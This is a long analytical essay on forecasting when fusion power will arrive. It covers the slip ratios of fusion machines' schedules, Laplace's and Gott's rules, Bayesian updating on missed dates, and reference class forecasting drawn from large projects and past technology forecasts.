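TFTR and the Joint European Torus (JET), a larger tokamak in England, started only months apart. Researchers hoped that both would reach break-even, a Q of 1. TFTR's best result was 0.28, in May 1994, and JET's was 0.63, in October 1997. Both machines have since closed without reaching break-even.

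Princeton's TFTR has a mixed record on dates. JET ran the first deuterium-tritium experiments, in November 1991. But TFTR began its own in December 1993, meeting the date that the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee had recommended three years earlier. The machine had already been running for years when the committee recommended that date, so most possible causes of delay no longer applied.

Other machines have never run, so their performance targets remain untested. In December 1988 *Physics World* reported that Paul Thomas of JET and Mike Key, a laser physicist, thought "the next generation of experiments" should be able to demonstrate ignition. When Windridge checked on the candidates thirty years later, Europe had abandoned its Next European Torus, Italy's IGNITOR was on hold indefinitely, and ITER was still under construction. Laser experiments have since achieved ignition, but magnetic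 confinement experiments have not.

Thomas told Windridge that the optimism of 1988 had been "rather thoroughly dissipated", and that people had underestimated both the scale of the work and the difficulty of getting money. By then Thomas had joined Tokamak Energy, which builds smaller tokamaks, and Windridge was a consultant there. Both had some reason to favour the view that the big public projects had taken the wrong path, but the list of cancelled and delayed machines does not depend on their opinions.

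Germany's Wendelstein 7-X was simply late. It is a stellarator, a machine that uses coils with complex shapes to twist its magnetic field and does not need a large current in the plasma. It started in December 2015, years behind its first schedule, and two years later it set the record triple product for a stellarator.

SPARC may turn out to be similar. Its builder, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, split off from MIT in 2018, according to World Nuclear News. When the company raised $1.8 billion in December 2021, it aimed to reach a Q above 1 by 2025. Wurzel and Hsu's update gives 2027. In August this year the chief executive said the machine was "about 80% complete" (Trabish (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

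The company's latest account, by Shankland, still gives no month for first plasma. First plasma will come before any attempt at a Q above 1, and the operators will then raise the power gradually. They have tested 13 of the main magnets, which outside physicists had considered the biggest risk. If the 2027 date holds, a delay of about two years would be good by this field's standards for a new kind of machine.

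### The ratios together

The table below uses the earliest specific date that a plan or announcement gave for each milestone. It leaves out JET and Wendelstein 7-X because their first firm dates are harder to establish.

| Machine and milestone | Promise made | Date promised | Date reached or now expected | Slip ratio by December 2026 | Slip ratio if the current date holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
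| TFTR, first plasma | 1976 | Mid-1981 | December 1982 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| NIF, Q above 1 | 2006 | 2012 | December 2022 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| ITER, first plasma | 2006 | 2016 | 2034 | At least 2.0 | 2.8 |
| ITER, deuterium-tritium operation | 2006 | 2026 | 2039 | At least 1.0 | 1.65 |
| SPARC, Q above 1 | 2021 | 2025 | 2027 | At least 1.25 | 1.5 |

The median slip ratio is at least 1.3. If ITER and SPARC keep to their current dates, the median will be 1.65 and the ratios will range from 1.3 to 2.8. Counting NIF's promise from 2009, or using 2018 as the original due date for ITER's first plasma, would not change the median.

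Five ratios from four machines are a very small sample, and the two for ITER share most of their causes. Helion's abandoned 2024 date for net electricity would add a sixth ratio, of at least 1.7.

The bigger problem is that a slip ratio can be calculated only for things that eventually happen. TFTR and JET never reached break-even, and nobody built the Next European Torus or IGNITOR. These four cases have no finite ratio, but they can still count towards a median because each ranks above every case that does. Adding the two missed break-even aims raises the median from 1.65 to 2.7, and adding the two unbuilt machines raises it to 2.8. Adding the three large American tokamaks planned to follow TFTR would leave no finite median, but they are a special case because Congress never provided the money their dates depended on.

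A person judging a new machine therefore needs to estimate both the chance that it will ever do what its builders promise and the likely delay if it does. The median of 1.65 helps only with estimating the delay.

### Thirty years of progress, then thirty years without a record

The triple product is a plasma's density multiplied by its temperature and confinement time. It measures the plasma itself, whereas a schedule measures progress against what people hoped for. Wurzel and Hsu compiled the history of the triple product from published experiments. The values below are in units of 10¹⁸ keV·s/m³, where 1 keV is a temperature of about 11.6 million degrees.

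| Tokamak | Year | Triple product |
|---|---|---|
| T-3 | 1969 | 0.02 |
| PLT | 1976 | 3.2 |
| Alcator A | 1978 | 24 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 120 |
| JET | 1991 | 610 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 790 |
| SPARC | Projected for 2027 | About 6,200 |
| ITER | Projected for 2039 | 7,400 |

From 1969 to 1995 the record rose about forty-thousandfold, and no tokamak in the compilation has beaten TFTR's value since.

*Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* (2024), a critique of the tokamak programme, gives a higher record, 1,600 in the same units, for Japan's JT-60 in about 2000. Much of the difference probably comes from how researchers calculate confinement time. Suppose a plasma holds 8 MJ of heat and receives 20 megawatts (MW), of which 10 MW is still warming it up. The JT-60 team would count only the other 10 MW as lost and get 8 ÷ 10, or 0.8 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu divide by the full 20 MW and get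 0.4 seconds. Either method works if the rest of the calculation is consistent with it, but mixing them is misleading. By either figure, the record is more than 25 years old.

The usual explanation for the slowdown is money. Wurzel and Hsu found that many fusion designs improve quickly at first, then slow down as they approach a Q of 1, where the next machine becomes extremely expensive. NIF cost $3.5 billion, and they put ITER at more than $25 billion. The critique of tokamaks compares the triple product with computer chips, which improved at about the same rate. Chip makers could fund each improvement by selling the chips they already had, while tokamak builders had nothing to sell and had to ask governments to fund each larger machine.

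The plateau also makes the field look more idle than it was. The most energetic shots in JET's 2021 and 2023 deuterium-tritium campaigns reached a Q of only 0.33 and 0.37. But the researchers were testing longer pulses and ways of running ITER, and those shots produced 59 and 69 MJ of fusion energy, each a record for a magnetic machine at the time.

A higher triple product also doesn't always mean more fusion energy. TFTR set its record with an exceptionally hot plasma, while JET got a much better Q at a lower triple product. Engineers can trade density against confinement time without changing the gain, but they can't trade either for temperature, because the fuel fuses well only within a certain temperature range. The measure isn't useful at all for NIF's best shots, because the fuel burns so strongly that it blows itself apart sooner, which lowers the triple product as the energy output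 rises.

Fast early progress is weak evidence that a company will reach a Q of 1 on schedule. FuZE, a machine built by Zap Energy, reached about 1.2 in 2022, if its confinement time is as long as the researchers assume. A French tokamak had reached 1.3 in 1974. Zap Energy's design may be cheaper to improve than a tokamak, and the company can use fifty years of research that the French team did not have. But fast progress is normal at that level, and tokamaks made it too.

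The argument for SPARC is more direct. Its projected triple product is about eight times the tokamak record, and tokamak builders made a jump of that size between 1976 and 1978. A Q of 1 also requires much less than the full design value, so SPARC could fall short of its design and still reach that milestone, if it works at all.

### From an experiment to a power plant

A first power plant could well slip more than these machines did. It needs a licence and has to keep working, with the fuel and materials problems that brings, whereas an experiment succeeds if it works once for a few seconds. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical fusion power needs a Q of at least about 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers, far above the best results so far. ITER had trouble with joints and pipes before it had made any plasma, and a plant will have more of them that nobody has made before.

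Plant dates also tend to depend on an earlier machine. Suppose a company promises an experiment in four years and a plant six years after that, and both stages take 1.5 times as long as planned. The plant arrives after 15 years instead of ten, so its slip ratio is still 1.5. The chance of success suffers more. If each stage has a 70 per cent chance of working as designed, the chance that both do is only 49 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

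There are also good reasons to expect less delay. ITER has the worst ratio in the table, but its magnets were divided among six governments, which a single company would not have to do. TFTR and SPARC, each run by one organisation, have the lowest ratios, although SPARC's could still rise. Wurzel and Hsu point out that many newer projects treat low cost as a central aim and that their designers do not need to reinvent the physics, the computer models or much of the engineering. Suppliers who learned to make parts for ITER can make them for others. If a plant closely resembles an experiment that already works, its builders should not need the ten years that NIF's researchers spent searching for the right conditions.

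The arguments for a longer delay seem somewhat stronger for the first plant, because so many of its systems will be new at once. The slip ratios of experiments are therefore best used as an optimistic starting point. A plant promised in ten years would take about 16 or 17 years at the median ratio and 28 at ITER's, if its builders finish it and it works.

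## What probability can be calculated from a record that contains only misses?

People who want the probability that a fusion plant will be running ten years from now often count the missed dates, because slip ratios can't be used to calculate it.

Suppose someone lists 20 dates for fusion electricity that have come due, and all 20 were missed. *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines* quotes one such date from Tri Alpha, now called TAE, which gave 2015 to 2020 for a working commercial reactor. The share of successes in the list is zero, but 20 misses don't prove that the next date has no chance of being met.

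The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this problem, known as the rule of succession:

chance of success next time = (successes so far + 1) ÷ (attempts so far + 2)

With no successes in 20 attempts, the rule gives 1 ÷ 22, or 4.5 per cent.

Laplace assumed that every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and that before the first attempt every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. Twenty failures in a row would happen about once in a million times if p were 50 per cent, but 82 per cent of the time if p were 1 per cent. Averaging all the values of p, with more weight on those that fit the 20 failures better, gives a 1/22 chance that the next attempt succeeds.

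Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* describes how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Because the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, he put the odds that it would rise tomorrow at about 1.8 million to one. According to Arbital, the rule suits only someone with no reason to favour one rate over another, and anyone who knows how the sun works has such reasons. The 4.5 per cent for fusion has a more basic fault because the 20 dates were not 20 attempts.

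### Twenty claims about one event

All 20 dates refer to the same event, the start of the first fusion plant. If no plant exists by December 2026, every target date up to then has failed, however many people gave one. If another hundred people had predicted fusion by 2000, the list would contain 120 misses and the rule would give 1 ÷ 122, or 0.8 per cent, although nothing about fusion would have changed. Counting all 20 dates as a single failed attempt would give 1 ÷ 3, or 33 per cent.

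One of the builder's 20 kitchens could be ready on time while the next was late, so the customer learned something new from each. Fusion predictions, by contrast, fail together and may one day succeed together. If a plant starts up in 2039, everyone who predicted one by 2040 will be right, including people who copied the date from someone else.

The series also ends at its first success, because nobody will predict when the first plant will start once one is running. Every date that expires before then is a miss. The record at the end of 2026 would look the same whether the first plant starts in 2027 or 2150. NIF's record looked just as bad in November 2022, a month before it reached a Q above 1.

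The misses are still evidence, because they rule out the possibility that fusion was easy enough to achieve by now. Counting the years without a fusion plant is a better way to measure the strength of that evidence than counting the people who predicted one.

### Counting years instead

Treat each year as one attempt, and let T be the number of years so far without a plant. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a plant next year at 1 ÷ (T + 2), so the chance of another year without one is (T + 1) ÷ (T + 2). If that year passes without a plant, there have been T + 1 failures, and the chance of a further failure is (T + 2) ÷ (T + 3). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, set out this chain of multiplications. For m years with no plant, it is:

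(T + 1)/(T + 2) × (T + 2)/(T + 3) × … × (T + m)/(T + m + 1) = (T + 1)/(T + m + 1)

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that a plant arrives within m years:

m ÷ (T + m + 1)

If we count from 1955, when Bhabha gave his date, T is 71. The chance of a plant within ten years is 10 ÷ 82, or 12 per cent. It rises to 22 per cent within 20 years, 29 per cent within 30 years and 50 per cent within 72 years, by 2098.

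The count could also start later. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* suggests starting at the point before which failure reveals very little about the chance of later success. The report is about AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person, but its method works for any technology that does not exist yet. For fusion, one reasonable choice is 1976, when American planners first attached detailed costs to their dates. That makes T 50 and gives a 16 per cent chance of success within ten years and a 28 per cent chance within 20.

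The formula also needs a fixed definition of the event. Gullström (2026), in *Fusionsboom*, reports that fusion technology lit several light bulbs in June. That may count as a success under another definition, but it doesn't end the run of misses here because the event is net electricity.

### A coin toss in 1956

Counting years solves the problem of claims that fail together, but it keeps Laplace's assumption that every value of p was equally plausible at the start. At the end of 1955, with T at zero, the formula would have given a 50 per cent chance of a fusion plant by the end of 1956 and a 91 per cent chance by the end of 1965, which is more optimistic than Bhabha's prediction of two decades.

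The early figures also depend on the unit of time. Davidson calculates that counting in months would raise the ten-year figure from 91 to 99 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate the problem with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another decade without an earthquake at 67 per cent. The other treats each year as a separate trial and gets 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula without the added 1, m ÷ (T + m), which gives the same answer in any unit.

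After 71 years this correction hardly matters, since it raises the ten-year chance for fusion only from 12.2 to 12.3 per cent. The optimism about the first year matters much more. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version shares it, and that both formulas do badly when success was always likely to take a long time. For example, if the fusion count started in 2021, on the theory that private money began a new era, T would be only 5, and Laplace's formula would give a 63 per cent chance of a plant within ten years, mostly because there had been so few years in which to fail.

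Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1 in N, the chance in the next year after T failures is 1 ÷ (N + T), and the same multiplication as before gives:

chance of a plant within m years = m ÷ (T + m + N − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's version again. Setting it to 100 assumes that the work had an even chance, at the start, of succeeding within 99 years. If the count of years without success starts in 1955, the chance of success in the next ten years is then 10 ÷ 180, or about 6 per cent.

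| Chance in the first year | Counting from | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1955 | 12% | 22% | 29% |
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1976 | 16% | 28% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 1955 | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 1976 | 6% | 12% | 17% |
| 1 in 300 | 1955 | 3% | 5% | 8% |

With a low first-year chance, the starting date matters little. Even counting from 2021 gives only 9 per cent within ten years. The result depends mainly on N, which has to come from outside fusion's own record. For artificial general intelligence, Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The most relevant evidence in Davidson's report is a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. Davidson allows for the failures that such a list leaves out. Fusion could reasonably have a different N,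 but 2 is too low given how long such projects take.

The 71 years without a plant are also evidence against a first-year chance of 1 in 2. The probability of such a run was only 1 in 72, or 1.4 per cent, under Laplace's version, compared with 58 per cent under the version that starts at 1 in 100. Someone who trusted the two equally in 1955 should now favour the 1-in-100 version by about 42 to one. The 6 per cent is therefore a better estimate than the 12 per cent, even if the fusion record is the only evidence.

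The same argument can't identify the best value of N, because a long series of failures always fits a lower chance of success at least as well. Starting at 1 in 300 would have raised the probability of 71 years of failure to 81 per cent, and assuming that fusion plants will never work raises it to 100. Davidson therefore gives impossibility some probability at the start and updates it. Suppose someone in 1955 saw a 10 per cent chance that fusion would never produce net electricity. Under the 1-in-100 version, that doubt would have grown to 16 per cent by now, and including it would lower the ten-year chance of success from about 6 per cent to 5. Under Laplace's version, it would have grown to 89 per cent, lowering the ten-year chance from 12 per cent to little more than 1. Laplace's version was too optimistic at the start, because 71 years of failure on a hard project shouldn't turn a mild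 doubt into near certainty.

Years are also a crude measure of effort. Davidson's report includes versions that count researchers' working years or computing power, and a fusion forecaster could count money. If spending over the next ten years equals a third of all spending so far, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25 per cent, twice the result from counting years. The one-third is invented, and the formula still overestimates the chance of success at the start of the effort. But someone who expects the recent surge in funding to last has a reason to go above the figures in the table, provided that a lack of money was what held fusion back.

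### Gott's rule

The formula m ÷ (T + m) has a second origin in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, where Gott (1993) proposed it as a way to predict how long almost anything will last. Gott argued that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a thing's total lifetime, there is a 50 per cent chance that it falls in the second half, in which case the thing has no more time left than it has already lasted.

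Gott's rule, applied to the wait for fusion since 1955, gives a 12 per cent chance that the wait ends within ten years and an even chance that it ends within 71 years. Gott usually gives a 95 per cent range, which puts the remaining wait between 1/39 of the wait so far and 39 times it. For fusion, that means a first plant between 2028 and about the year 4800. The range is so wide because the formula uses only the length of the wait so far, and it would not help anyone deciding whether to invest.

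Under Gott's rule, the median estimate of the remaining wait always equals the time already spent waiting. Turchi remembered this pattern from decades of briefings. A sensible person who knew only how long the work had been going on would give the same estimates, even though they may sound like a field making excuses.

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that both usual derivations of the rule are wrong. Gott's argument works for something whose age the observer does not know. Once the observer learns the age, the prediction depends on the observer's prior beliefs about how long such things last, and assuming that the observation comes at an ordinary moment adds nothing.

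In 1999 Caves tested Gott's rule on dogs. He collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each an even chance of living to twice its age. For each dog, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would die before reaching that age. Gott refused, replying that the rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. By 2008 all six dogs were dead.

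*Space Longevity* reports Gott's own test, which followed the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. Of these, 94.55 per cent stayed in office for a time within the predicted 95 per cent range, with one case still undecided. The prediction was accurate, but it doesn't answer Caves's objection, because the errors for new and old leaders balance out across a large group at all stages of their careers. Fusion is a single case of known age, like one of the old dogs.

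Caves allows Gott's rule for things with no identifiable time scale. The rule is useless for dogs, for example, because we know roughly how long they live. Turchi thought that fusion had no time scale except the time already elapsed. If he was right, fusion is one of the few subjects that the rule suits. Turchi's view seems roughly right for forecasts of several decades, but it is wrong for the next few years, because machines take a roughly known time to build and anyone can find out which ones are under construction.

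A baseball team's wait for a title resembles the wait for fusion more closely than a dog's life does. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by 2005. Caves points out that if all 30 teams had the same chance each year, the figure would have been 26 per cent. The White Sox did win in 2005, but one result isn't enough to tell which figure was better. The 26 per cent depends on knowing how many teams compete each year, and there is no comparable fact from which to calculate a yearly chance for fusion.

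### A wait that never gets shorter

An atom of promethium-145, a radioactive metal, lasts about 25 years on average before it decays. If it has not decayed after ten years, or even after 70, it still has about 25 years left on average. Its chance of decaying in the next year stays at about 4 per cent for as long as it exists, so it has a constant hazard rate.

If fusion worked like this, a forecaster could say "25 years away, on average" every year and be right every time until the plant arrived. So the joke about fusion does not by itself show that anyone made a mistake. But physicists know the average life of promethium-145 from measuring enormous numbers of atoms, so one atom that lasts 71 years gives them no reason to change it. The 25 years for fusion is a guess about a single case, and 71 years without a plant is evidence against it.

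Most forecasters also gave a date, which is a different claim from a constant hazard. If a physicist predicted that a particular atom would decay by 1975, then by 2000, then by 2025, colleagues would be right to doubt the theory behind those dates.

With a constant hazard, the chance that nothing happens for t years is e^(−t ÷ average wait), where e is about 2.718. If the average wait for fusion is 25 years, the chance of 71 years without a plant is e^(−2.84), or about 6 per cent. If the average wait is 50 years, it is e^(−1.42), or about 24 per cent. The record is therefore about four times as likely with the longer wait, but 6 per cent is not low enough to rule out the shorter one.

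Suppose a forecaster in 1955 thought the two averages equally likely. To update, the forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each average by the probability of what happened if that average were correct, then scales the two results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Average wait | Belief in 1955 | Chance of 71 years without a plant | Belief × chance | Belief in 2026 | Chance of a plant within 10 years |
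|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 50% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 19% | 33% |
| 50 years | 50% | 24.2% | 12.1% | 81% | 18% |

Weighting the last column by the beliefs gives a ten-year chance of 26 per cent in 1955 and 21 per cent now, a small drop after seven decades of misses. A forecaster who was 80 per cent sure of the 25-year average in 1955 would still give that average a 49 per cent chance now.

The drop is small because the forecaster considered only two possibilities, both fairly hopeful. A second forecaster adds an average wait of 200 years and gives all three possibilities equal belief in 1955. After the same missed dates, this forecaster gives the 200-year wait 70 per cent of the belief, and the ten-year chance is 10 per cent instead of 21. The difference comes from the possibilities each forecaster considered before the work began, since both saw the same misses.

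### How far to discount a date

The missed dates are much better evidence of how little a new date should change anyone's mind. When speakers announce that a plant is ten years away, the odds of a plant within ten years should be multiplied by how often they say this when it is true, divided by how often they say it when it is false.

The misses measure false alarms directly. Nobody has measured how often speakers announce a ten-year date when a plant really is ten years away, because no such case is known, but the frequency can't exceed 100 per cent. This limits how much an announcement can raise the odds that a plant is coming. Suppose, using an invented figure, that one kind of company would announce a ten-year date 80 per cent of the time even when no plant was coming. Its announcement can then multiply the odds by at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. A listener who started at 12 per cent should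 go no higher than about 15 per cent, and one who started at 6 per cent no higher than about 7.

If the speaker raises false alarms only 20 per cent of the time, the odds could rise fivefold, which would raise a probability of 12 per cent to about 40 per cent. So a forecast of fusion in ten years deserves more attention from a committee that has said for decades that fusion is far off than from a company looking for investors.

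However unreliable the speaker, a new date should lower the estimate only if the speaker is more likely to promise a plant when none is coming than when one is. If the promise carries no information, the estimate should stay at 6 or 12 per cent. People who laugh at a new date often go beyond ignoring it and treat it as a sign that fusion will not come.

Some researchers also try to estimate fusion's arrival date from past forecasts. Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plotted forecasts published between 1986 and 2025, fitted straight lines to them, and concluded that a conventional magnetic reactor would not be available in the foreseeable future. The review of 45 publications used the same kind of data and concluded that progress was accelerating. Both conclusions rest on using opinions about how far away fusion is as if they were measurements. Rafelski and Steinmetz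 also apply their conclusion inconsistently. Their plot covers all kinds of fusion projects, yet they write that they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were operating before 2039.

### Progress through the steps

The year-counting methods all treat a year in the 1950s as at least as good a chance to build a plant as a year in the 2020s. Many people find that absurd. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, argued that the first attempts at any invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes likely only once its prerequisites exist, then soon becomes almost inevitable.

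Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials before finding a good filament for the light bulb and might have found it on the first day. The first commenter replied that Edison's trials came near the end of about a century of work on electric lighting, and that inventors in ancient Greece could have tried for hundreds of years without producing a bulb. Fusion looks more like that century of work than the search for a filament, because no lucky adjustment to Spitzer's first machine would have turned it into a power station.

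A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a plant requires three steps in order, and each takes 20 years on average once the one before it is complete. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Steps still to complete | Chance of a plant within 10 years |
|---|---|
| Three | 1.4% |
| Two | 9% |
| One | 39% |

No plant exists in any of the three cases, so a list of missed dates can't show which one applies, even though the chance of success is almost thirty times higher in the last case than in the first.

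Someone who doesn't know how many steps remain can average over the possibilities. After 71 years without a plant, the model with steps then gives a 26 per cent chance of one in the next ten years. A model with a constant hazard and the same average total wait, 60 years, gives 15 per cent. Both models give about a 31 per cent chance of going 71 years without a plant, so the misses are no reason to prefer either. In the model with steps, the chance of a plant within ten years rose from 1.4 to 26 per cent while the field was missing every date.

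In a similar comparison, Davidson found that after a few decades, models with and without steps gave results within a factor of two of each other. Assuming a constant chance is therefore a tolerable approximation for someone who doesn't know how far the work has come. But people do know something about fusion's progress, and that knowledge can change the estimate by much more than a factor of two.

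In *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated this year), John Holdren, who led the cautious committee of 1989, examines the remaining steps. He calculates that JET's best campaign would have yielded about 7 MW of electricity from a system that drew about 500 MW, roughly seventy times as much. He recalls that fuel pellets for laser fusion cost about $10,000 each, while a power plant would need them to cost a few cents. He thinks the problems that come after energy break-even are "not much easier than the breakeven problem itself". If he is right, more than one hard step remains, and the 26 per cent from the model with steps is too high.

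Holdren would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. Counting years from 1955 supports his bet. It gives a 24 per cent chance that at least one plant will produce net electricity by then, or 12 per cent with the lower starting chance, and a commercial plant is harder to build.

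## Which other technologies and projects should fusion be compared with?

Fusion's own record can rule out very optimistic starting assumptions, but a good starting assumption has to come from the history of other technologies and projects. The choice of which ones to include can change the resulting estimate severalfold.

### One plant, many classes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed this difficulty, now called the reference class problem, in a 1949 book on probability. To put a probability on a single event, we have to place it in a class of similar events and count how often the outcome occurs there. But every event belongs to many classes. A 40-year-old man with tuberculosis is one of all 40-year-old men, one of all tuberculosis patients, and one of the 40-year-old men who have tuberculosis, and each group has its own death rate.

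A fusion plant that a start-up promises for 2035 can be classed with earlier fusion promises, nuclear power stations, new energy technologies and the first products of young companies. Even perfect statistics on all four classes would not show which one to take the base rate from.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For the patient, that means 40-year-old men with tuberculosis, if doctors have followed enough of them. For the fusion plant, the narrowest class is earlier dates for fusion plants, but its statistics are unreliable because the dates all concern one event. Nuclear power stations offer more than a hundred separate cases but resemble a fusion plant much less.

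Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the problem arise for the theory that defines a probability as a frequency within a class and also for its rivals, including some that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. Some philosophers treat the problem as a defect of the frequency theory alone. Hájek's solution is to make every probability conditional. A plant has one chance of being late given that it is a nuclear project and another given that it is the first of its kind, and neither is its "true" chance. This settles the philosophical problem, but Hájek concedes that the practical one remains, since an investor still has to act on one number.

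### The outside view

Choosing a class is awkward, but ignoring classes tends to work badly. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people rely on information about the case at hand and neglect information about how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo later called the first approach the inside view and the second, using similar cases, the outside view.

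Their best-known example came from Kahneman's own work. He was on a team writing a school course on decision-making, and its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's expert on school courses, whose own estimate was in that range, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. Kahneman's team took about eight years, a slip ratio of more than 3 even against its longest estimate.

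Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a way to combine the two views:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (inside estimate − class average)

Here r measures how closely such estimates have matched outcomes in the past, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Suppose that similar projects took 25 years on average, a company promises its plant in ten, and r is 0.2. The corrected estimate is 25 + 0.2 × (10 − 25), or 22 years. If r were 0, the promise would be worthless and the estimate would stay at 25. (The numbers are invented.)

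An average ignores what people have learned about a particular machine, such as the successful tests of SPARC's magnets. The formula accounts for such knowledge through r, but only to the extent that similar knowledge has led to accurate estimates before. No fusion plants have been finished, so nobody can measure r for them, and the class average has to come from other technologies or projects.

### Large projects

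Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects, works out how their overruns were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first use, in transport, and argues that the same problems and cures apply to power plants and aerospace projects.

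A technical annex from Britain's National Infrastructure Commission applies reference class forecasting to nuclear power. According to the annex, the procedure moves the best guess towards the usual result for the class and widens the range around it. The procedure also allows for surprises nobody has thought of, because the overruns of past projects already include the effects of their surprises.

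Flyvbjerg's database covers about 16,000 projects. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5 per cent of projects ran over budget, over schedule or both, and that the average cost overrun was 62 per cent. The type of project makes an enormous difference, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*:

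| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Fossil fuel plants | 16% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar power | 1% |

Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* reports a similar overall pattern in a separate set of power projects. More than three-quarters of them ran over budget, and the average overrun across the whole set was 66 per cent.

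Nuclear projects take 65 per cent longer than planned on average, according to Flyvbjerg's 2023 book, as quoted in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. That is a slip ratio of 1.65, which happens to equal the median for the five fusion milestones if ITER and SPARC keep to their current dates.

Averages can mislead here because a few very large overruns pull them up. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind, the National Infrastructure Commission's annex gives an average cost overrun of 95 per cent but a median of 47 per cent. If a company budgets $5 billion for such a reactor, it has an even chance of costing more than about $7.4 billion, while the average result is nearly $10 billion. The schedule overrun averages 61 per cent and has a median of 40 per cent. The averages are more useful to an investor in many plants, while the median schedule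 overrun gives an even-odds date for a single plant.

The builders of the reactors in this class already knew that uranium would heat water, and overruns are normally measured from the decision to build. A fusion company's date often includes years of research that must succeed before anyone can make that decision. The overrun figures also leave out projects that were never finished. Nuclear power is therefore a good reference class for a fusion plant that is under construction and whose design rests on a machine that has already worked. It would make forecasts much too optimistic for a plant that depends on an experiment nobody has yet run.

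### Choosing the class that suits you

Average overruns range from 1 to 120 per cent across classes of project, so almost anyone can find a class that supports a view they already hold. A company that plans small factory-made machines can compare itself with solar farms, and its critics can compare it with nuclear power stations. Both would be taking the outside view, but their choice of class would bring back the optimism or pessimism that the outside view was supposed to remove.

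One safeguard is to try several reference classes and see whether the estimate changes. The expected delay barely changes, since work on both nuclear stations and fusion experiments seems to take roughly one and a half times as long as planned. The estimated chance that a plant ever works varies much more between classes.

Forecasters can also choose the comparison class before they look at its results. If they write down "the first power station of each new type" and then collect every case that fits, they can't drop inconvenient ones unnoticed. Researchers take the same precaution when they register a study's plan in advance.

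When several classes remain plausible, a forecaster can average their rates and give more weight to the closer matches. The weights are a matter of judgement, but two people who disagree can see whether they differ over the weights or the rates. A close match should share the causes of delay, such as unproven physics or very large machines that engineers can't test in small pieces, and not just the word "nuclear". Inside Climate News attributes much of nuclear power's record to the complexity and individuality of each plant and to safety requirements that nearly everything be right from the start. A solar farm, by contrast, repeats one simple unit thousands of times. A fusion company would have to show that its plant is also built from simple, repeated units before it could use solar power's 1 per cent figure.

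### How often technology forecasts come true

Long-range forecasts about technology in general are a better reference class for how often a promised technology arrives at all, which overruns can't show. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45 per cent had an average rating that counted as accurate.

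The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and generating power. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than half were. Albright argues that computing and communication did better because they already had steady trends towards higher performance and lower cost in 1967. Fusion had a similar trend in performance until the 1990s, but not in cost.

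Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser supports a literal reading by citing their separate list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83 per cent, so each of the 100 likelier innovations should have had a higher chance.

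*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked a larger and more varied sample of 435 forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, from documents published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast counted as a success if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast period, so a 20-year forecast could be up to six years early or late. By that standard, 35 per cent succeeded.

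| Group of forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 56 of 135 | 41% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 of 32 | 31% |
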